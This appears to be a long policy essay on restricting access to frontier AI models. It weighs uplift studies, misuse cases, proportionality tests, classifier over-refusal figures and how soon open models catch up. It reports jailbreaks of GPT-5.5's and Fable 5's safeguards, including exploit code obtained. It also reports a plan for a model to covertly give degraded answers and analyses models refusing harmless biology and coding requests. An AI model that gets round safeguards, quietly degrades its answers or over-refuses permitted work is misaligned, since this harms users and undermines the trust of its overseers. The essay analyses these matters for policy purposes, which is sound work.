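A model can do well on tests without helping its user much. The best evidence on this comes from biology, where Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using the kind of virus that gene therapists work with. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

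The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't prove that AI doesn't help novices, because so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

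Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group reached each step in all but one case. After seeing how few people had finished, the team designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

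The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. A bigger limitation is that the models date from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The volunteers also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They were novices, and their average may understate what a trained person would gain, because someone with a biology degree asks better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

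AI seems to help more with work on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They also describe two earlier studies of attack planning, one run by OpenAI on its own model GPT-4, that found no significant benefit. A December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The main result of Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't support that claim, though the cell-growing result does slightly.

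All these studies compare AI with no AI, but judging a restriction requires comparing the restricted model with the models people can still use. An unvetted biologist who triggers Fable's classifiers still gets an answer from an older Claude model, and can also download an open-weight model. If the restricted model is far more useful than a search engine but only slightly more useful than the models everyone already has, restricting it would achieve little.

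No comparable laboratory trial exists for cybersecurity. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much its tested models could help a human attacker. A model's capability is a closer guide to that help when the model can carry out the whole attack from a single instruction, because the user no longer needs much skill. The user would still have to get past the safeguards, break into a real network and avoid detection. Rob T. Lee of Dragos, an industrial security company that tested OpenAI's restricted models, says the skill needed to prepare an attack is falling. He is well placed to judge, but this is one expert's opinion and nobody has measured the change.

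### Whether restriction stops misuse

Spies and criminals use AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, a publicly available programming tool, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the case to support its prediction that sophisticated attackers will make more use of AI agents that work largely on their own.

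The spies had pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Vetting is meant to check such claims, so this is probably the best real example in its favour. However, a patient intelligence service can set up a genuine company or steal an approved user's account. Anthropic caught this group by monitoring its own traffic, which doesn't require vetting users.

Anthropic had reported cases of ordinary crime three months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes one criminal who used Claude to steal data and set ransom demands, and another with little technical skill who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files) that he had built with Claude. The unskilled criminal looks like a clear case of uplift, though we don't know what he could have done with other tools.

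In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote its conclusion that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat, but that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic has an interest in showing that the danger is real and that it catches offenders, but admitting that its controls are routinely evaded reflects badly on it.

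The attacker got access in each of these cases, so none of them shows a restriction preventing an attack. They do show that some people want these tools for harmful purposes, and that the controls of the time did not keep all of them out.

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, which is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on restricted access. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm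 how effective the final version was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used the similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

If restricting Mythos Preview was preventing many attacks, the release of GPT-5.5 should have let many of them happen. Nobody seems to have published a count of attacks that would show whether it did. Even an unchanged count would be hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5's safeguards may have stopped less determined attackers, others may have needed months to learn how to use the model, and victims often discover break-ins late. The six hours of expert work that AISI needed are also enough to deter a casual attacker, though not an intelligence service. The UK government's press release put the equivalent figure for an earlier generation of models at minutes.

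### Why prevented misuse is hard to observe

A company knows how many people it refuses access, but not how many attacks this prevents. In a made-up example, OpenAI turns away 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom were planning an attack. Fifteen of these switch to another model, three fall back on older methods and two give up. The restriction has prevented two attacks and perhaps weakened three more, but OpenAI's records show only 1,000 refusals, and the would-be victims can't report attacks that never happened.

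It is also hard to learn from attacks that do happen whether restricting access works. Engadget mentions that an "AI-powered hack" took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. That could be evidence that restriction failed, that it should have covered more models, or, if the attackers used an open-weight model, that it is pointless. Investigators would have to establish which model the attackers used and how they got it to know which explanation is right.

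Waiting for data is not a workable way to find out whether restricting access prevents pandemics. In the previous section's invented example, opening a capability to everyone added a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic each year. We would almost certainly see no difference in our lifetimes between a restriction that removed all of this risk and one that did nothing.

Researchers could get better data on hacking. CSIS wants the US government and industry to build a system for tracking breaches, mainly to recognise similar attacks and decide what to repair first. If the system also recorded which AI model the attackers used, researchers could compare attacks before and after each expansion of access. AI companies could let an independent body check whether applicants they refused later appeared in criminal investigations, though this would raise privacy problems. They could also invite outsiders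 to apply under false identities, as banks and airports do to test their security, and publish how many were approved.

The most direct evidence of how much help the restriction withholds would come from a trial that gave comparable groups of people the public version of a model, the version reserved for vetted users, or the best open-weight alternative, and set them the same harmless tasks. This would also work for biology, where disasters will hopefully always be too rare to provide statistical evidence.

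### What defenders have found and repaired

Most of what we know about the benefits to defenders comes from OpenAI, and the evidence is much clearer for finding flaws than for repairing them. OpenAI concedes that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization", because someone still has to write a fix and get it installed.

The strongest result is for the Firefox browser, in which OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified all of them as high severity, so the rating doesn't depend on OpenAI's own judgment. Mozilla has since released fixes for many of the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, pointed out that several generations of AI models had already helped to harden its code,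 so not just any tool would have caught these flaws.

Repairs to Linux were further behind. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, and The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* (2026) described work on other fixes as still in progress. SiliconANGLE reports that an earlier restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, helped OpenAI's engineers find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google patched, and three in a popular database.

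OpenAI's own staff made all of these discoveries and would have made them even if OpenAI had shared the models with nobody. The discoveries are therefore a good reason to allow time for repairs before release, but a weak reason to give approved customers something that Tomas can't have.

The evidence from outside users is more mixed. Quartz reported in May 2026 that, by OpenAI's count, the company's code-scanning tool Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. By June, OpenAI claimed that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed and that software had detected over 500,000 as fixed, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*. These larger totals are less informative because they are not limited to serious flaws and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked them.

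Palo Alto Networks, a security company that uses Daybreak, examined more than 130 of its products and found 75 security issues, which it mapped to 26 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* attributes this to "AI-assisted testing", which could mean a restricted model, a public one or both. OpenAI published a testimonial in which the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, another security company, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day on some problems that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks. SpecterOps knows the subject, since it helped AISI build Zero Energy, but a customer's praise on the seller's website isn't independent evidence.

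Epoch AI puts Anthropic's commitment to Project Glasswing at more than $100 million, but that figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the project's partners fixed. CSIS, which doesn't sell models or access to them, judges that AI can speed up monitoring and some kinds of repair, but that the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled settings. Many organisations also lack the staff to act on what a model finds.

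Restriction also hurts defence, because fewer people are looking for flaws. Tomas might have found one that the bank's analysts missed. To show that the head start outweighs this harm, Anthropic and OpenAI would need to count the serious flaws that approved outsiders found and most users patched before an equally capable model reached the public. Neither company appears to have published that number.

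## Proportionality and the least restrictive means

Nobody knows how much misuse restricted access prevents, but OpenAI and Anthropic still have to decide whom to restrict and how far. Courts often have similarly incomplete evidence when they judge restrictions, and in many countries they use the proportionality test. The test replaces the vague question of whether a restriction goes too far with four narrower ones.

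### The four steps

The best-known version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil. Under the drug law of the time, once prosecutors had proved possession, he had to prove that he did not intend to sell it, or the court would convict him of trafficking. The judges held that this infringed his right to be presumed innocent, and then considered whether the government could justify the infringement. In the form most courts now use, the test has these steps:

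1. **Legitimate aim.** The purpose must be important enough to justify limiting a right. Fighting the drug trade easily qualified.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve the aim. The Canadian law failed here, because having a small amount of a drug does not make someone a likely dealer.
3. **Necessity.** No milder measure would work about as well.
4. **Balance.** The measure must not cost more than it gains, even if nothing milder would work.

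The government has to prove its case, just as Gosepath's presumption of equality puts the burden on whoever treats people unequally.

European courts apply similar steps. In 1958 Germany's Constitutional Court heard the case of a qualified pharmacist whom Bavaria had barred from opening a shop because officials thought the area had enough pharmacies. The court ruled that a state should first regulate how pharmacists work, then what qualifications they need, and may shut out qualified people only if those milder measures cannot avert a serious danger. By that reasoning, barring Tomas, the freelance security researcher, regardless of his skill and honesty would need a much stronger justification than regulating how he uses the tool. The European Court of Human Rights gives national governments more latitude and does not always require the mildest measure.

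American courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to certain kinds of law, such as those that classify people by race or restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and, in speech cases, that it uses the least restrictive means. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had led many cable companies to show sexual channels only at night, because households that objected could instead ask their cable company to block the channels.

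Strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step. Suppose that blocking every question about virology were the only way to stop people from designing pathogens with AI. A court applying strict scrutiny could uphold the block because the aim is compelling and nothing milder works. A Canadian or German court would still weigh the block's harm to virologists and to people waiting for vaccines.

### Why a company should meet a test for governments

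Courts apply these tests to governments, and Tomas has no constitutional right to OpenAI's products. But anyone who burdens one person for the safety of others needs the same kind of justification. A private hospital that banned visitors during an outbreak would owe families an explanation of why the ban helps and why masks would not be enough. AI companies also say they restrict access to protect the public, and it's reasonable to hold them to that reason.

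A company cannot fine or imprison anyone, though, and a customer it refuses can go elsewhere. This justifies a lighter standard where other models are about as good, but it matters less when two or three companies control the only tools that can do the work. However, a company that must defend every refusal as if in court may not release the model at all. It seems fair to expect companies to answer honestly at each step, and to give better evidence where people have fewer alternatives.

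The aim of a restriction is not always obvious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that Anthropic first planned to have Claude Fable 5 give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. After a day of angry criticism, it decided to switch those users openly to an older model instead. Whether the aim was safety or protection from rivals, the open switch is clearly the milder measure. A researcher who knows about the switch can take the question elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives worse answers may publish a wrong result. Secrecy might have hindered more copiers, but only by misleading honest users as well.

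### From monitoring to withholding

To judge whether a restriction is necessary, one needs a list of alternatives. From mildest to most severe, a company can:

1. monitor how people use the model and act against misuse afterwards;
2. refuse a few narrow topics to everyone;
3. vet people who want help with those topics and leave the rest of the model open;
4. vet everyone who wants to use the model at all;
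5. withhold the model from all outside users.

The order is only rough, because a refusal that covers most of biology burdens more people than vetting for exploit-writing alone. Vetting restricts Mara, the bank's analyst, less than a universal refusal would, because she can pass it. But unlike a universal refusal, vetting also collects private information and ranks people by how much the company trusts them.

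Monitoring leaves honest users with full access, so a company should have a reason for restricting access as well. The usual reason is that misuse can happen faster than the company can respond. If the model writes a working exploit in one answer, the company can close the account but can't get the exploit back. Monitoring is more useful against attacks that take days of requests or cause damage that victims can repair. It can also be more or less intrusive. Help Net Security describes a trial version of Anthropic's monitoring that checks prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic doesn't have to keep them.

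The 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*, by Ee and colleagues, describes three approaches to access. For lower-risk capabilities, developers "promote access" by opening the tool up and encouraging defenders to adopt it. For medium-risk capabilities, they "manage access" by combining restriction with efforts to reach particular defenders. For the highest-risk capabilities, they "deny by default" and give access only to selected defenders. All three approaches give some defenders access, because the strategy is meant to put defenders ahead of attackers.

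It is sensible to match the severity of a restriction to the danger, but a restriction matched this way can still be broader than necessary. If a model is extremely dangerous in one subject and harmless in the rest, the company can deny access to that subject by default and leave everything else open. Ee and colleagues also choose defenders partly by how much other people depend on them. This is a good way to decide whom to help first, but having few clients doesn't make Tomas more dangerous, so it is a poor reason to refuse him.

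One of their example schemes might help Tomas anyway. The owner of a highly capable system, perhaps a government, keeps tight control of it but uses it to run realistic test attacks for other organisations. Tomas's clients would learn where their defences fail without anyone having to trust him with the tool. He would still lose the work, so the scheme would help his clients more than him.

### A restriction cut by topic

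*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail how to restrict biology topics instead of whole models. It sorts questions into three groups. The narrowest covers topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Models should refuse to answer these questions for general users, and only biosecurity specialists who pass extra vetting might get answers. A wider group covers dual-use laboratory methods, such as general techniques for engineering viruses, which verified researchers could ask about. The rest of biology stays open to everyone, including basic questions about alarming subjects.

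Fifteen specialists wrote 542 test questions, and the researchers put them to 52 models from ten developers. Models should refuse 398 of the questions when an unvetted user asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the 398, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% and answered at least 86.3%. Sonnet therefore correctly refused about six more questions than Opus, but it also wrongly refused at least 14 more. Whether the extra restriction was justified depends on how dangerous those six questions were.

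The trade-off between blocking dangerous questions and answering harmless ones isn't fixed. When the researchers retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, its refusal rate on the restricted questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions had hardly changed. A permissive model is probably easier to improve than a strict one. Still, a developer that says it must block ordinary biology to block weapons work should have to explain why Google could block more of the restricted questions without blocking many more harmless ones.

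How well a narrow restriction works depends on its list of topics. One topic, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question about it.

BioTIER also raises a problem at the suitability step, because a person whom Anthropic refuses can ask DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model that answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. But Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the answer was correct or would work in a laboratory. A developer should therefore concentrate its restrictions on topics where its own model's answers are more useful than DeepSeek's.

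### When a necessary restriction stops being necessary

Understanding AI found that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, even the question "What is protein?" could get a user switched to a weaker model. Anthropic had done this deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably harmless. It does so because classifiers make mistakes, and some dangerous requests would get through if it blocked only those that looked dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

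The blogger thezvi defended this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative to a heavily filtered Fable was the older Opus model for every request, not an unfiltered Mythos. Anthropic makes a similar case in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), saying that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. If so, the broad block passed the necessity step at launch. Biologists got Opus for their blocked questions, as they would have during a delay, and everyone else got a better model.

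This defence has a limited life. A company can make almost any restriction look generous by comparing it with releasing nothing. Once it has had time to build a more precise filter, it should compare the restriction with that filter instead. The blocks on Fable changed several times in five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched | Almost all biology requests blocked |
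| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cyber classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests flagged |
| 7 August | New rules and training for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1 |

The July change is the hardest to justify. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government imposed its June export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier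 that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

If Anthropic's account is right, the new block fails the suitability step, at least for that technique, because an attacker can get the same help from another model. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding. It could also argue that a wider margin stops worse techniques that nobody has found yet. The block may also have been a condition of getting Fable back on sale, which would be a reason to sympathise with Anthropic but would not make the block necessary.

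The classifier seems to have made the model less useful to honest users. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared the original and returned versions on Mercor's own tests. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on a test of debugging software using data from a running system, but barely changed on a test of professional office work, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor did not isolate the classifier as the cause, but the pattern fits Anthropic's warning about debugging.

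The August change shows how a less restrictive measure can become available. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier blocks, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. People could then ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design because they are dual-use.

September's improvement came partly from a more accurate classifier and partly from Anthropic's decision to allow some work it had previously blocked. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic's explanation that people could now use Fable to find vulnerabilities, "though not to develop exploits for them".

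If the August and November figures describe similar requests, a biologist who faced 100 blocks at launch would have faced 15 after August and about 9 with Fable 5.2. TecAdmin reports that November's 55% fall was in blocks on legitimate requests, while Help Net Security reports only that there were fewer blocks. The difference matters because a company can always reduce blocks by letting more dangerous requests through. If Anthropic is right that the protection did not weaken, the extra blocks in Fable 5.1 were unnecessary by November and it would now be wrong to bring them back, even if they were unavoidable in September.

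A company therefore has to keep looking for milder measures after it imposes a restriction. It could commit to reviewing each block every few months or give it an expiry date. The remaining biology blocks need a new justification, since Anthropic can now vet professional biologists for access to those subjects.

### Weighing what remains

A restriction may be suitable and necessary but still cost too much. Judges often announce the result of this last step without showing how they reached it. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, proposed a "weight formula" to make the reasoning visible. Applied to access, it is:

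Weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line represents the case for access and the bottom line the case for restriction. I₁ is how seriously the restriction sets back the excluded person, and I₂ is how serious the harm would be without the restriction. W₁ and W₂ are the abstract weights of the two interests, their importance apart from the particular case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence for each side's claims. A result above 1 favours access, a result below 1 favours restriction, and a result of exactly 1 is a tie.

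Alexy grades losses as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and reliability as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. To keep the example simple, we can give research and public safety equal abstract weights, so W₁ and W₂ cancel out. Some people would give research more weight because international law recognises a right to science, though governments may limit it.

Suppose a refusal forces Tomas to turn down some work, which is a moderate and certain loss. The restriction is meant to prevent serious harm, but the evidence that it does so has a reliability of only 1/2. The result is 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie. If better evidence raised the reliability to 1, the result would be 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2, which favours restriction. The table gives the results for other losses, each weighed against a serious harm.

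| Loss to the excluded person | Reliability 1 | Reliability 1/2 | Reliability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1/4, restrict | 1/2, restrict | 1, tie |
| Moderate (2) | 1/2, restrict | 1, tie | 2, allow access |
| Serious (4) | 1, tie | 2, allow access | 4, allow access |

The reliability grade has to cover the whole claim that opening access would lead to serious harm, so impressive test results alone do not justify a grade of 1.

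A company can break the tie without new evidence by reducing the user's loss. If OpenAI let Tomas use the tool on a monitored machine, his loss might fall from moderate to light, which would lower the result to 1/2. The same restriction can also give different results for different people. A block on virology might be a light loss for a dermatologist and a serious one for a virologist. At a reliability of 1/2, the result would be 1/2 for the dermatologist and 2 for the virologist. This is a good argument for keeping the block and vetting virologists.

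When a case is tied, Alexy lets the legislature decide. An elected parliament has some claim to that discretion that OpenAI lacks. If the company bears the burden of justifying unequal access, a tie means it hasn't yet done so. Many people will think this rule too risky for a capability that could cause a pandemic, and the formula does handle catastrophes badly. On the three-grade scale, a break-in at one hospital and a pandemic could both count as "serious". Reliability also measures how good the evidence is, not how likely the harm is, so a well-established 1-in-10,000 risk would get the same reliability grade as a certain harm. Alexy allowed finer scales, but somebody would still have to decide how to grade an enormous harm that will probably never happen.

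Critics object more generally that the numbers give a false impression of precision. The American judge Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that balancing unlike interests was like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Nobody has measured whether Tomas's loss is half as bad as a cyberattack. The choice of numbers can also decide the case. If a serious harm counts as 3 instead of 4, the tie above becomes 2 ÷ (3 × 1/2) = 4/3, and Tomas should get access.

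The best reply is that the numbers stand for judgments that people have to make and defend anyway. Writing them down lets Tomas see whether OpenAI thinks his loss is light or its evidence is strong, so he can dispute the right point. It also makes inconsistency easier to spot, such as calling the same evidence reliable when refusing freelancers and doubtful when approving banks. But the formula can't do more than that, so if a reasonable change in the scale reverses the result, the company should treat the case as a tie and look for a way to reduce the loss.

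## Temporary restriction when others soon catch up

A coming restriction harms Tomas less if it is short. If a company restricts a capability for four months while defenders repair the worst flaws, and then opens it to everyone, Tomas has to wait but eventually gets access. This works only if attackers can't get an equally good tool in the meantime, defenders use the time, and the restriction really ends.

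OpenAI tried something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a fairly convincing news story. In February it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay had worked or that it had never been necessary.

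Others had also caught up by August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. For the last two and a half months of the delay, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model much like one that anyone could download. There was also little that people could fix during the delay, since no update could make newspaper readers harder to fool. Software is different, because an exploit stops working once a maintainer has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.

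### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes the best-known argument for using such a delay. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote it in 2025 against proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Her premise is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of ability gets much cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

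A restriction on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder to enforce over time. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She thinks society should use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, and she doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. For cybersecurity, her examples of preparation include training the operators of power and water systems, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adaptation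 as a complement to restricting what models can do.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay general access, which burdens people like Tomas, or forecasters can spot a dangerous capability earlier, so preparation starts sooner. Better forecasts don't burden Tomas, so a company that relies on delay should also invest in them. Toner admits that buffers may turn out too short, for example if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

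### How long the lead lasts

Testers estimate closed models' lead by measuring how old a closed model is when the best open-weight model matches it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lead of four months on an index that combines many kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate, from October. The table adds figures from CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and from a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

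| Source | Date | Abilities tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

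The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. AISI found a lag of four months on short, separate tasks and almost seven on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the general lag by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months should be closer to eight, which is CAISI's estimate. A company planning a restriction probably shouldn't count on open models taking more than four months to catch up at hacking.

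Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how quickly such an estimate can become outdated. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models averaged 76.2%. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32%, still better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Supporters of restriction could take some comfort from the size of the American lead.

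Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, had been equally confident earlier that month. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, he said that GLM-5.2 was good at detecting one common kind of flaw, but that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic later ran its own ExploitBench comparison, counting only complete exploits. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

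### From Mythos Preview to general release

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, it had no plans to release the model widely. It expected the repairs to take "many months" and promised a progress report after 90 days, according to TheZvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months.

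On 9 June, before the 90 days were up, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. For a novelist or an accountant, the restriction lasted about two months. But Fable came with safeguards that still block exploit-writing in December, so Tomas has been waiting for eight months.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for only two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. It also let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Going by ExploitBench alone, Anthropic's partners therefore had a little under five months before anyone could download a tool about as good as Mythos Preview.

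### What a lead repairs

How much defenders can do in that time depends on how fast they work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining known flaws every 60 days. After a lead of t days, the share they have repaired is:

Share repaired = 1 − (1/2)^(t/60)

The 60 days is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Lead | Share repaired | Gain from the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 29 points |
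| 60 days | 50% | 21 points |
| 120 days | 75% | 10 points |
| 210 days | 91% | 4 points |

The 120-day and 210-day rows roughly match the ends of AISI's range. Z.ai's two weeks would be enough to repair about 15% of the flaws. The last column matters most for fairness, because each month of waiting burdens Tomas about equally, but only an eighth as many flaws are repaired in the seventh month as in the first.

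The lead is also shorter for anyone who joins late. A hospital group that Anthropic admits on day 90 of a 120-day lead has 30 days left. At this rate, it repairs 29% of its flaws before the lead ends, compared with 75% for the first partners, who had all 120 days. A slow application process therefore reduces the repair time that is supposed to justify the restriction.

Some defenders have worked far faster than this. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The restricted model was only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says its engineers had also become much better at directing AI models and filtering out false alarms.

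The formula assumes a fixed list of flaws, but the list keeps growing. Months after Mozilla's April repairs, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more serious flaws in the same browser. If AI tools find ten new flaws a day and defenders repair half of the backlog every 60 days, the backlog levels off at about 870 flaws, however long the lead lasts.

In October so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people began to speak of "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes reports that emergency responders were strained, and interprets them as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing the internet. The strain could also mean that people are finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them. If so, a longer lead for vetted users would mostly add to the list of unrepaired flaws.

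### Whose flaws remain

An average repair rate does not show who is still exposed when the lead ends. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, of which 800 are in software with a professional security team that repairs half of its remaining flaws every 30 days. The other 200 are in places like the hospital with the locally written records system, where repairing half takes 240 days. After 120 days, 50 flaws remain in the first group and 141 in the second. The slow organisations started with a fifth of the flaws and now have almost three-quarters of those left.

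They may also be in more danger than before. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair, to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox is open source, so the repaired code can be public before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

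In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, says attackers adapt much faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

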